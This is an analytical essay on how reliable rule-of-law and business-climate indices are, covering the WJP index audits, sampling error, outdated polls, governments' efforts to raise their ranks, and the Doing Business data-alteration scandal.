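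The Joint Research Centre's *JRC Statistical Audit of the WJP Rule of Law Index 2014* (2014) covers 99 countries and has two main parts. The first checks whether the index's components belong together. The auditors used principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of the eight factors that accounts for the most variation between countries. That combination accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. Countries that do well on one factor mostly do well on the others, so averaging the factors loses little information.

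In the second part, the auditors rebuilt the index using other defensible choices. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights, moving each factor's weight up or down by as much as a quarter, from 12.5 per cent to anywhere between 9.4 and 15.6 per cent. They applied these sets to four versions of the index, which used either arithmetic or geometric means and either left gaps in the data or filled them with estimates. For nine in ten countries, the published overall rank was within about one place of the median rank across the 4,000 simulations.

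That is a good result, but a country's published rank can be close to the middle of its simulated ranks even when those ranks vary widely. Belarus was 50th, and it ranked between 49th and 61st in 90 per cent of the simulations. The United States was 19th in nearly all of them. Ranks vary most for countries with uneven scores, because they depend more on how far the formula lets high scores make up for low ones. Uzbekistan was 5th for order and security but 97th for constraints on government powers. Its published rank was 73rd, but its simulated range was 78th to 84th. Ukraine's published rank was also outside its simulated range. This is odd, because a quarter of the simulations changed only the weights and kept the organisation's own averages and treatment of gaps. The auditors do not explain the discrepancy, but they may have worked from slightly different figures.

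They also checked whether equal weights gave the sub-factors equal influence, by estimating how much less countries would differ on a factor if one sub-factor were the same everywhere. In civil justice, the estimated reduction was 82 per cent for the most influential sub-factor and only 39 per cent for unreasonable delay, although both had the same weight. Delay is one of seven sub-factors in one of eight factors, so it makes up 1.8 per cent of the overall score. If AI tools reduced court delays enough to raise a country's delay score from 0.4 to 0.7, a huge change, its overall score would rise by 0.005. The organisation publishes scores to two decimal places, so the improvement might not show.

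The audit can't settle whether the index measures the rule of law. The weights varied by only a quarter, so none of the simulations came close to a thin definition of the rule of law. The auditors also assumed that the data contained no errors. If lawyers in some country were too afraid to criticise the courts, all 4,000 simulations would still use their answers. A strong common component could arise because the eight factors are all parts of the rule of law, or because respondents who dislike their government mark it down on every question.

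The auditors also warn that robustness is not a sign of quality. If the components of an index are highly correlated, changing their weights hardly affects the ranking, but the components may be measuring the same thing. An index that counted the homicide rate three times under different names, for example, would pass every test of its weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, likewise link the share of robust comparisons to how closely the components agree.

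Statistical coherence can even conflict with a sensible definition. The audit found that order and security was the least coherent of the eight factors in the overall score, with a reliability of 0.62, when statisticians usually want at least 0.7. Leaving out civil conflict would have raised the reliability to 0.73. But a country in a civil war does not have order and security, even if civil conflict correlates poorly with crime rates. The auditors called for a careful revision of the factor, and the World Justice Project still rightly includes civil conflict in it.

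The most recent audit that the World Justice Project cites, by Kovacic and Caperna (2022), addressed one of the earlier gaps. It tested how much the 2021 index's scores and ranks depend on the household poll and on the number of people polled. The organisation quotes the audit's verdict that the index is "a reliable tool". In statistics, a reliable measure is one that gives consistent results, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable. The OECD handbook, on which the JRC based its 2014 audit, does not claim to establish more than this. It takes no position on particular theoretical frameworks and leaves other experts in the field to judge whether an index is fit for its purpose.

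## How much of a change in score is real

*México es el cuarto país con la mayor caída* (Castillo, 2026) reports that Mexico dropped from 121st to 125th in the 2026 rule-of-law index as its score fell by 0.01, to 0.39. The rule of law in Mexico may well have weakened. But a score can also move because different people answered the questionnaires, the publisher changed its method, or a new survey replaced one from years ago, which makes a slow change appear all at once. The published figure shows only the combined effect of these changes.

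### Sampling error

The World Justice Project has about 29 expert questionnaires per country, so a country's score can fall just because a pessimistic lawyer replaced an optimistic one. It therefore tests whether each yearly change in a factor score is larger than such changes in respondents would normally produce. The test uses a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing from the answers already collected.

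For each country and factor, the organisation first subtracts last year's score from this year's. It then pools the respondents from both years and randomly draws a sample as large as the original, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. It does this 100 times and calculates a score for each sample. Because the pool mixes the two years, the 100 scores differ only by chance, and their spread gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The organisation then uses a t-test to compare the actual change with the standard error. It marks the change with an asterisk if one that large would occur less than one time in ten when nothing had changed, which statisticians call testing at the 10 per cent level.

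Suppose a country's criminal justice score falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and the standard error of the change is 0.02. In a reasonably large sample, a change must exceed about 1.65 standard errors to get an asterisk. Here that is 0.033, so the fall of 0.03 doesn't get one. With four times as many respondents, the standard error would halve and the same fall would easily get an asterisk. A missing asterisk is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, and the organisation concedes that its test may miss small changes in countries with few experts. A hundred draws is also rather few, because the standard error they produce is itself uncertain by about 7 per cent, enough to add or remove an asterisk in a borderline case. Using 10,000 draws would take little more than extra computer time.

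The bigger problem is the number of tests. With 143 countries and eight factors, there are 1,144. If nothing had changed in any country, a tenth of the tests, about 114, would still produce an asterisk, and roughly half of those would look like improvements. If its eight tests were independent, a country with no real change would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one asterisk (1 − 0.9⁸). The tests are not independent, because the same people answer questions on several factors, so false asterisks will tend to cluster in fewer countries, but the expected total is still 114.

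Asterisks are still useful, because if an edition had 400 of them, most would probably reflect more than chance. But a journalist who searches 1,144 results for the most striking one will quite often pick one that arose by chance. Testing at the 1 per cent level would cut the expected number of false alarms to about 11, though it would also miss more real changes.

### Margins of error at the World Bank

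The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and colleagues launched in the 1990s, are the best-known attempt to print a margin of error beside every country's score. They rate more than 200 countries and territories on six dimensions of governance, including the rule of law and control of corruption. The team builds the scores entirely from the ratings and surveys of dozens of other organisations, which have included Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the World Justice Project.

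Its statistical model treats each source as a noisy reading of a quantity that nobody can observe directly:

source's rating = true level of governance + that source's error

(The model first puts all the sources on a common scale, on which true governance has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.) It estimates how noisy a source is from how far that source departs from the others. Precise sources then get more weight:

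estimate = sum of (rating ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 + sum of (1 ÷ error variance))

standard error = 1 ÷ √(1 + sum of (1 ÷ error variance))

Suppose three sources all rate a country at 1.0, and each has an error variance of 0.5. The model estimates the country's score at 0.86 (6 ÷ 7) rather than 1.0, because it pulls countries with few sources towards the world average. The standard error is 0.38, which gives a 90 per cent interval from about 0.24 to 1.48. With twelve such sources, the estimate rises to 0.96 and the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 1.29.

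These intervals account only for errors that the sources make independently of one another. If twelve organisations employ analysts who read the same newspapers and one another's reports, their scores may amount to only three or four independent readings. Their agreement would narrow the model's interval even if they all made the same mistake.

Melissa Thomas raised a different objection in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010), about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The rule-of-law indicator covers contract enforcement, property rights, police, courts and the likelihood of crime. She argued that its makers had not shown that these belong to a single concept or that the combined score measures it. The margin of error doesn't address this objection, because it describes how precisely the model has estimated the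 score, not whether the score measures the rule of law.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi replied that construct validity is of little use as a test when scholars disagree on what governance means. They added that Thomas had not shown that the alleged flaw led to wrong results in practice. The first point is weaker, because an index maker can still choose a definition and check the indicators against it. The second is fairer, since a vague definition may matter little to a user who wants a broad impression of how well a country is run. But it could seriously mislead someone studying whether faster courts attract investment, because the score also reflects crime.

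In the version Thomas criticised, the model also set the world average to zero in every year, so if governance had worsened equally in every country, no score would have changed. The makers defended this by noting that their sources showed little sign of a worldwide trend, but nobody could use the indicators to detect a global decline like the one the World Justice Project reports.

### From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

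Small errors in scores become large errors in ranks when countries' scores are close together. *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, 2012) re-estimated three indices, of human development, political freedom and the ease of doing business, with a model that accounts for uncertainty. Many countries were too similar for the data to put them in a definite order. The published rankings emphasised differences even though the main finding was similarity, and they were most reliable for comparing countries at the top with those at the bottom.

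In 2025, Cyprus and Malta swapped places in the rule-of-law index. The Cyprus Mail reported Cyprus's rise to 30th, and MaltaToday's *Malta slips one place in global rule of law rankings* reported Malta's drop to 31st with the same score of 0.67, after a fall of 0.2 per cent. That fall was little more than a thousandth of a point, so "about 30th" would have described both countries accurately in both years.

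How wide an honest interval would be depends on the country. In the 2026 index LawFuel puts New Zealand seventh with 0.83, and Mexico came 125th with 0.39. That is 118 places across 44 hundredths of a point, or nearly three places per hundredth. If a country's true score could lie 0.02 either side of the published one, its rank would span about eleven places on average. Mexico's fall of four places fits comfortably inside such a range. (This counts only error in the data. A different choice of weights would widen the range further.)

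### Ten-year-old polls

The 2025 rule-of-law index rests partly on a household poll of "over 215,000" people, a total accumulated since 2011. The samples that the World Justice Project lists for each country add up to about that number, but only 1,600 of these people answered in 2025, in Kuwait and Thailand.

In 81 of the 143 countries, the latest poll took place in 2019 or earlier. Cambodia's only poll is from 2014, and Canada's is from 2017. Afghanistan's latest is from 2019, two years before the Taliban returned to power, and Myanmar's is from 2018, before the coup. Hong Kong's is from 2017, three years before the national security law. In places like these, the poll reflects a political order that has since ended, but it usually still counts as much as the experts' answers.

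A poll reused from the previous edition cannot explain a change in score. According to the World Justice Project's *Index Methodology 2024* (2024), the 2024 edition already drew on over 214,000 households, so it must have included the large round of polls from spring 2024. Nearly all movement between the 2024 and 2025 editions therefore came from the expert questionnaires, including the declines that made headlines. The World Justice Project (2025) listed the largest as Russia (down 4.9 per cent), Sudan (down 4.4) and Mozambique (down 3.9), whose latest polls date from 2018, 2021 and 2018 respectively.

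Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* reported that the United States had the sixth-largest fall. One cause it lists is the perception that officials who commit misconduct go unpunished. The index last polled the American public in 2021, so the change in perception must have come from lawyers and academics, not the general public.

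Reusing an old poll hides part of a change in score until a new poll replaces it. Suppose half of a country's score comes from a poll of residents and half from experts, and both groups would now give 0.50 where they once gave 0.60. While the old poll is still in use, the index shows 0.55, half the true fall. When the new poll arrives, the other half appears in a single year, and readers may blame whatever happened that year. That drop, from 0.55 to 0.50, is 9 per cent, nearly twice the size of Russia's.

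The replacement may also use a different method. Hungary's 2017 poll was conducted face to face in three cities, while the 2024 poll was online and national. Some people will admit online, but not to an interviewer, that they have paid a bribe, and villagers may deal with different officials than people in Budapest do. A difference between the two polls could therefore come from the change in method, the wider coverage, or political change in Hungary over those seven years.

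The count of 114 false asterisks may be too high. Poll answers that appear unchanged in both years cannot create a difference between those years, and returning experts, who see their previous answers, often repeat them. If the bootstrap treats all these answers as fresh draws, it overstates the noise and therefore the number of false asterisks.

### Rebuilding the past with a new method

Changes of method are the easiest of the four reasons to isolate, because the publisher can apply the new method to the old year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did this for its 2026 dashboard of the rule of law for business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard Technical Appendix* (2026) explains that the dashboard had changed since the fifth edition, so its makers reconstructed the 2021 scores with the 2026 method. The published change then splits into two parts:

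published change = (2026 score − rebuilt 2021 score) + (rebuilt 2021 score − original 2021 score)

The second part is the effect of the method alone, since both figures describe the same year. The rebuilding lowered Algeria's 2021 score by about 15 points and raised Argentina's percentile rank by about 26. Suppose a country whose 2021 score also fell by 15 points in the rebuilding had scored 60 in the original 2021 edition and 50 in the 2026 edition. Comparing the two reports would show a fall of 10 points. But the rebuilt 2021 score would be 45, so on a consistent method the country would have improved by 5 points.

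The main report, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard* (2026), has a chapter on interpreting changes and an annex with comparable scores for both years. This is good practice that other index makers could copy whenever they replace a source or a scale. However, a publisher can recalculate an old year's scores only if the new sources cover that year, and the change between comparable scores still includes sampling error. The recalculation also doesn't show which method was right about Algeria.

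The World Justice Project needed this less in 2025 because it kept every question from the year before. That rules out one of the four explanations for that edition's score changes, except for any effect of the new polls in Kuwait and Thailand.

### What the 2026 rule-of-law results support

Scores fell in 62 per cent of countries in the 2026 index, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026). Freedom of opinion declined in 64 per cent of countries and freedom of assembly in 67 per cent, while the courts became less able to check the government in 63 per cent. About half of the countries improved on access to civil justice. Denmark, Norway and Finland lead the ranking, and Venezuela is last again. The United States, Spain, Russia and China were among the countries whose scores fell, according to Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo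 sufre un deterioro* (2026).

The 62 per cent of countries that declined includes falls of any size. Malta's fall of a thousandth of a point counted as a decline, as did Russia's fall of 4.9 per cent. *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline* (Pingen, 2025) reports that 68 per cent of countries declined in 2025 and 32 per cent improved. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so no country was counted as unchanged.

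Even so, sampling luck is unlikely to explain the overall decline. If nothing had changed and each country's score rose or fell on a coin toss, about 72 of the 143 would fall, and the number would be between 60 and 83 in 19 years out of 20. About 97 fell in 2025 and about 89 in 2026. More countries have now fallen than risen for nine years running. The data do not support the claim that the decline slowed in 2026, because a difference of eight countries could easily be chance.

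The coin-toss calculation assumes that errors in different countries are unrelated. A worldwide change of mood among experts would break that assumption, and the 2026 results depend heavily on experts. The household total is again 215,000, which suggests few new polls, though a new poll can replace an old one of the same size. There were 3,400 experts in 2026 and more than 4,100 expert questionnaires in 2025. If the two figures count the same thing, the sample shrank by 17 per cent, which would make the typical standard error about 10 per cent larger. Some of the people whose answers shaped the 2025 scores would also be missing from 2026. The organisation could check how much this matters by recalculating both years with only the experts who answered in both.

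Rzeczpospolita reports that over 86 per cent of countries had at least one lasting decline in their safeguards against authoritarian rule in the past five years. This finding needs more caution, because a single decline is enough for a country to count. If each country had eight safeguards, and each safeguard had a one-in-five chance of showing a lasting decline through noise alone, 83 per cent of countries would count. The figure is much stronger evidence of real decline if the organisation defines "lasting" strictly.

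Poland's rule-of-law score improved more than any other country's over three years, rising 4.22 per cent since 2023, although it rose less than 1 per cent in the last year. The World Justice Project credits the revival of democratic checks, and Poland did change government in December 2023. But the polling behind the score also changed. The 2023 score used a 2018 poll of Warsaw, Krakow and Lodz, and the organisation has since added a national poll of 5,252 people from 2024. The political change and the new poll may both have raised the score. If the organisation published scores based only on its experts' answers, readers could see whether Poland still comes first.

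### Late results and fast technology

Even an accurate change in score appears well after the events it reflects. For the 2025 index, experts answered between February and June, and the results were published on 28 October. A law that took effect that July would first have influenced the next round of answers, published about 15 months after the law took effect. The Global Peace Index has a similar lag. Any effects of the 2026 war with Iran that its 2026 edition missed should appear in the 2027 edition, where someone glancing at the ranking could mistake them for a deterioration in 2027.

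The World Justice Project recognises that scores can depend on when the fieldwork happened, and it is trying out moving averages to smooth short-term swings. A three-year average would reduce noise, but it would show only a third of a sudden change in the first year. That delay is acceptable for institutions that change slowly. If a court builds up a backlog over a decade, the backlog will still be there when the average fully reflects it.

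The capabilities and uses of AI systems change within months. Suppose a country's courts start using a drafting assistant in July, replace it with a much better one in November and restrict its use the following March after a scandal. A yearly survey would combine all three periods into one score and publish it after all three had ended. An AI impact measure should therefore record, with every observation, which system each court was using and when. Otherwise nobody could later tell the two assistants apart in the data, let alone show that either caused a change.

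Surveying more often only partly solves the problem, because each round needs enough people. A pollster needs about 1,500 respondents in each round to detect a change of three percentage points, at the 10 per cent level, in a share near one half. If the question is only for people who have recently been to court, and they are one resident in twenty, the pollster has to poll 30,000 people every time. Court registries already count new claims and the days each case takes, and they could publish both monthly at far lower cost. Researchers could then see within weeks that filings had doubled, and use a large survey every year or two to find out whether people thought their hearing was fair.

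## How governments respond to being ranked, and how scores are manipulated

If a court registry has to publish its case times every month, the people who run the court might clear the old cases that hold up the queue, or they might close unfinished cases on the last day of the month and reopen them the next day. Both are reactivity, which is any change in behaviour that measurement causes, whether or not it improves the thing measured. Only the second is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to show.

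### Law schools, ministries and investors

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder gave the standard account of reactivity in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They interviewed administrators and professors at American law schools about the ranking published by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Schools had moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which the ranking counted, and away from applicants who needed the money. Some put weaker applicants into part-time courses, whose students the ranking left out at the time, or temporarily hired their own jobless graduates so that they would count as employed. The ranking also partly reinforced itself, because it relied on surveys of lawyers and academics, and a respondent who knows only a school's previous rank will probably repeat it. Interviews are a good way to uncover such tactics, but they can't show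 what the schools would have done without a ranking.

The best evidence on governments concerns the World Bank's Doing Business report, which from 2006 ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined the report's influence using statistics, an experiment and a case study of India. By 2015, more than 50 states had committees that used the report's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these states made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and dropped 13. Each reform also improved their rank more, by about 1.03 places compared with 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. But governments that wanted reform enough to set up a committee would probably have reformed more anyway. The study also had no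 dates for the committees, so it credits a committee founded in 2014 with reforms made in 2007.

They then tested whether reform sped up when the full ranking began in 2006, using four measures of how hard it is to start a business. After allowing for the existing trend, the number of procedures was about 2 per cent lower from 2006 and the cost about 5 per cent lower. Both results fall just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, and the other two measures show no clear change from the trend. The analysis treats every country as ranked from the same year, so it has no unranked group for comparison. The researchers call the effects modest.

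The experiment is more convincing, though it tests a narrower question. About 150 American investment professionals read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging market. One group also learned that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing, those who saw 30th averaged 1.13 points higher than those who saw 130th, but only 0.15 higher than those who saw no rank, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A bad rank seems to hurt more than a good one helps, although the gap between a bad rank and no rank shrank from 0.98 to 0.59 points, and became only borderline significant, once the researchers controlled for the investors' backgrounds. These results give politicians a reason to think that a better rank brings in money, but Doshi and colleagues stress that they don't prove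 it.

English-language press reports from 2016 quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking, and officials from half of those countries committed to reaching a particular rank. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia had declared in 2006 that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and other targets were just as ambitious.

| Country | Starting rank | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 100th | Top 20 within two years |
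| Indonesia | 109th | 40th |
| Russia | 120th in 2011 | 50th in 2015, 20th in 2018 |
| India | 130th | 50th, later 30th |

It is odd for a government to promise to reach a certain rank, because its rank depends on what other countries do. Kazakhstan and Serbia also wanted to be in the top 30, and if every country improves at the same pace, the ranking stays the same.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, campaigned on the issue and organised the civil service around it. Within about a month of his announcement, the industry department had published 46 proposals that followed the World Bank's Doing Business indicators almost exactly. The government also ranked India's own states on a 98-point plan, and Modi's finance minister used Bihar's 21st place in an election campaign against the state's chief minister. Indian officials also lobbied the Doing Business team for better scores.

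### Four ways to raise a rank

One of India's reforms cut the time it takes to register a business from 27 days to one. A government can lower such a figure in several ways. It can merge the offices involved, so that every founder really can register in a day. It can speed up only the kind of case the index measures, such as a standard company in the largest city, and leave the rest as slow as before. It can get officials or friendly lawyers to report one day when the true figure is ten. Or it can press the index maker to count differently.

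Merging the offices is real reform, and a false report is plainly gaming. The other two are harder to judge. A fast lane for standard companies does help their founders, even if the index then overstates the country's improvement. A government that complains about its score may be right, since index makers make mistakes.

Doing Business was especially vulnerable to reforms that changed only what it measured, because it mostly scored formal rules. In 2011, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared those scores with the World Bank's own surveys of firms and found that the legal requirements were largely unrelated to what happened in practice. In some countries that ranked poorly for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than in countries that ranked higher. A government could therefore improve its rank by shortening a legal procedure while builders waited as long as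 before. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, but they did not assess whether the reforms were any good.

### How Doing Business was built

The Doing Business index grew out of a study of the rules for starting a firm in 85 countries, which the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues published in 2002. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, the index expanded from 133 countries and 5 indicators in the 2004 edition to 190 countries and 12 indicators, 10 of which counted toward the ranking. With few exceptions, countries scored higher for anything that made regulation quicker or cheaper for firms. The purpose of a rule did not affect the score, so trade unions objected that the index ignored workers, and other critics said it played down environmental checks.

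The bank ranked countries to put pressure on their governments to reform. A staff paper that Djankov co-wrote in 2005 explained that a single rank creates this pressure because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2017 the index got more media mentions than seven rival business indices combined. The governments under pressure were also the bank's shareholders, borrowers and paying clients.

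### The dispute over Chile

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal that changes in method had unfairly moved Chile's rank and looked politically motivated. According to BloombergQuint's *Chile Weighs Impact of Controversy Over World Bank Ranking*, Chile had ranked as high as 34th under the conservative president Sebastián Piñera and as low as 57th under the socialist Michelle Bachelet. Its World Economic Forum competitiveness rank had stayed between 33rd and 35th for five years.

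Romer published a chart comparing the official ranks with those the old method would have produced. According to Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018), Chile would have fallen substantially under Piñera and then stayed roughly level under Bachelet, nearly the reverse of what the official ranks showed. Sandefur and Wadhwa, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, rebuilt the ranks from 2006 to 2018 using one method and a constant set of countries. They concluded that Chile's swings came from changes in method and that its laws and policies had barely changed.

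A reply also published by the Center for Global Development called this work "neither enlightening nor useful". Outside assessors had recommended broader indicators in 2013, and the bank had consulted academics and governments before adding measures of gender differences and reliable electricity. The reply discouraged comparing ranks across such changes. That is sound statistical advice, but the bank did not follow it consistently. It sent its chief executive to the event where Modi celebrated India's climb of 30 places in one year. Another commentary at the Center for Global Development pointed out that the largest differences for Chile were around ten places, which is "not a big deal" in such an imprecise ranking. That is statistically fair, but opponents of Chile's president had used the ranking against her.

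Romer soon withdrew the suggestion of political bias and wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation. The bank commissioned an outside audit, and Morck and Shou (2018), in *Sobre la integridad de los indicadores de Facilidad para hacer negocios*, addressed concerns that staff might have manipulated the figures for Chile or other countries and that constant changes of method made the indicators less useful. They found no evidence that anyone had manipulated Chile's figures. The documented effect in Chile's case therefore came from method, and a political motive was only ever suspected.

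Bank staff altered the data for China in October 2017. The auditors finished in June 2018, but the alteration did not come out until employees reported it in June 2020.

### China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan

The bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports the findings almost day by day.

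In 2017 the bank was asking its member states for more capital, and China was among the countries whose support mattered. Chinese officials had been complaining since May that their rank, 78th, did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. The office of the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, received the final ranks on 11 October, and the team approved the report for printing on 16 October.

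The next day Kim's aides asked the team to work out where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong, which ranked 5th on its own. The team found that China would rank 70th. On 18 October the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over the matter and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. Someone then suggested scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two, but that would have raised other countries' scores too.

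The team's leaders eventually looked for individual data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They worked with Djankov, who was by then an adviser to Georgieva. They chose three data points, one of which concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the team had originally given it only partial credit. The three changes raised China's score by nearly a point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. A senior manager told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

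Two years later, the team's draft list of most-improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. According to a manager, Djankov thought the report would not be credible with Jordan on top during its economic and social turmoil. He sent an employee to check Jordan's data, which proved correct, and the team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for legal rights and cut the estimated time to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so its data changed too, though its overall rank did not. Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice, some of it related to the ranking, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the country would make significant gains.

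Azerbaijan is the most debatable case. Djankov suspected its government of improperly influencing the private-sector experts who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but left out three of them on his instructions. The country's score fell by nearly two points, and it dropped off the list. Djankov told the investigators that the decision was correct. He may have been right about the government, but there was no written rule for when staff could disregard reforms they had already confirmed, so nobody could tell whether he was making a justified correction or acting on a grudge.

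Employees told the investigators that they went along with the changes because they were afraid. Some were on short contracts, and losing the job could have meant leaving the United States. Team members did not raise their concerns with the department's management until Djankov had left.

The improper pressure in these findings came from inside the bank, from people who anticipated what an important member state would want. Machen and colleagues state that the findings imply no inappropriate conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often took a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered the changes. Djankov denied any role in the China revision, but the investigators considered his colleagues' accounts more credible because emails and building access records supported them.

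Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the report came out. She said in a statement, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). The fund's executive board met eight times about the case and questioned both her and the lawyers (MercoPress, 2021). It decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role and expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021). Her role remains unresolved, because inconclusive evidence does not show that the accusation was false. The board's decision does not cast doubt on the alterations themselves, which the bank's own earlier review had confirmed.

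### What replaced it

The bank's directors released the investigation on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the bank ended Doing Business the same day. Its successor, Business Ready, covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in the edition published in December 2025. The bank promises to cover 164 by the end of 2026 (World Bank, *Business Ready 2025*, 2025).

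Business Ready gives each economy three scores from 0 to 100, one for the quality of its regulations, one for its public services and one for how efficiently the two work in practice. It also scores ten topics, including labour and market competition, and groups economies into fifths, but it has no official overall rank. The 2025 edition drew on nearly 5,000 local experts and on surveys of 58,000 firms, so it relies less on formal rules than Doing Business did. The World Bank also publishes detailed data and the files needed to reproduce its results.

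People have kept ranking countries anyway. Reuters reported which countries took the "top spots" in the first edition (Lawder, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*). In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' Anti-Red Tape Authority welcomed 53rd place out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026). Anyone can rank countries overall by averaging the three scores, and the bank's own report plots that average in several charts.

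Governments still plan reforms around the scores. *Reforms to improve B READY ranking* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan's company regulator approved changes designed to improve the country's result, including automatic sharing of company records with the tax authority. Pakistan had come 17th for business entry, one of the ten topics, but the line under the newspaper's headline says only that it "ranked 17th among 101 economies". Sharing records automatically matches what the bank says top performers do. It would also save firms from submitting the same information twice, so it may well be worth doing regardless of its effect on the score.

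### Evidence on peace, the rule of law and SDG 16

There is no publicly known inquiry of comparable depth into the Global Peace Index, the WJP Rule of Law Index or the SDG 16 data. That is weak evidence that they have not been manipulated, since the China alteration stayed hidden for more than two and a half years and came out only because employees reported it. In documented cases, governments have distorted or suppressed the kinds of data these measures use, usually for reasons unrelated to an index.

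Colombia's special peace court estimated in 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and falsely reported them as guerrillas who died in combat. Commanders had rewarded units for high body counts. Such false reports move deaths from the murder statistics to the war statistics, but the incentive came from the army's own count, and nobody has shown that officers were thinking of international rankings.

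Mexico's figures on disappearances are disputed. In 2023 the government reviewed a register of more than 110,000 missing people and announced that it could confirm only 12,377 as disappeared. Karla Quintana, who had resigned that year as head of the national search commission, accused the government of trying to lower the number. She knew the register well, but her claim about the government's motive is unproven. The president said that the register had been inflated to damage his government. The dispute matters for SDG 16 because murder victims whose bodies are never found are usually missing from the homicide rate.

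Crime figures can be badly wrong even when no one has conspired to falsify them. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared reports from the public with police records. It estimated that the police failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes and 26 per cent of reported sexual offences. The causes included heavy workloads and poor training as well as pressure to meet targets.

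Homicide, police numbers and prisoner numbers carry about an eighth of the weight in the Global Peace Index, and the data come largely from government records. A government that falsified all three could improve its score, but it would have much less control over Uppsala's count of war deaths. Homicide figures can also be checked, because many countries record killings in both police records and death certificates. If the police figure fell well below the figure from death certificates soon after a minister promised to cut murders, the gap would warrant investigation.

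Evidence that governments assign officials to raise a rank is easier to find, but it is weak evidence of gaming. In 2020 India's government began monitoring its performance on 29 global indices and made particular ministries responsible for them. Its stated aims were reform and a better position. A ministry could try to raise India's rank by improving the courts or by trying to win over the people who fill in questionnaires.

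Governments can intimidate the organisations that conduct surveys. In 2018 Twaweza, a Tanzanian research organisation, published a poll showing that the president's approval had fallen to 55 per cent. The state science commission threatened Twaweza with legal action for polling without a permit, and the authorities confiscated its director's passport. The poll was not part of the World Justice Project's rule-of-law index, but a local firm that conducts interviews for the index might fear similar treatment.

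The index's small panels of experts are another weak point. Suppose a government got friendly lawyers onto the panel, and each scored the country 0.4 higher than the person they replaced. If experts supply half of the score, replacing three of 29 experts, or about a tenth, would raise the total by 0.02, enough to move a country in the middle of the table up five or six places. The World Justice Project makes this difficult by vetting its experts and not letting governments choose them, and there is no public evidence that any government has managed it. Djankov suspected Azerbaijan of this kind of interference, but his own team's check mostly failed to support the suspicion.

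The argument that governments game the peace and rule-of-law indices rests on their having the motive and opportunity to do so. For SDG 16, it also rests on the pressure that some governments put on members of the group choosing its indicators. It is not known whether any state has deliberately hurried trials to reduce its share of unsentenced prisoners.

### Which defences would have worked

Publishing the raw data is the most popular remedy, and it worked well in Chile's case. Sandefur and Wadhwa could test the effect of the method because the bank had put its scores for each indicator online. Raw data would probably not have exposed the change to China's data, because the team deliberately made its changes on points where experts disagreed. To detect it, outsiders would have needed the experts' original answers and a log of every change made after the first calculation, with the reason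 and the name of the person who approved it. The original answers are harder to publish for an index about repression, because a lawyer whose answers are recognised could go to prison. But the Global Peace Index and the rule-of-law index could both publish the log without identifying any respondent.

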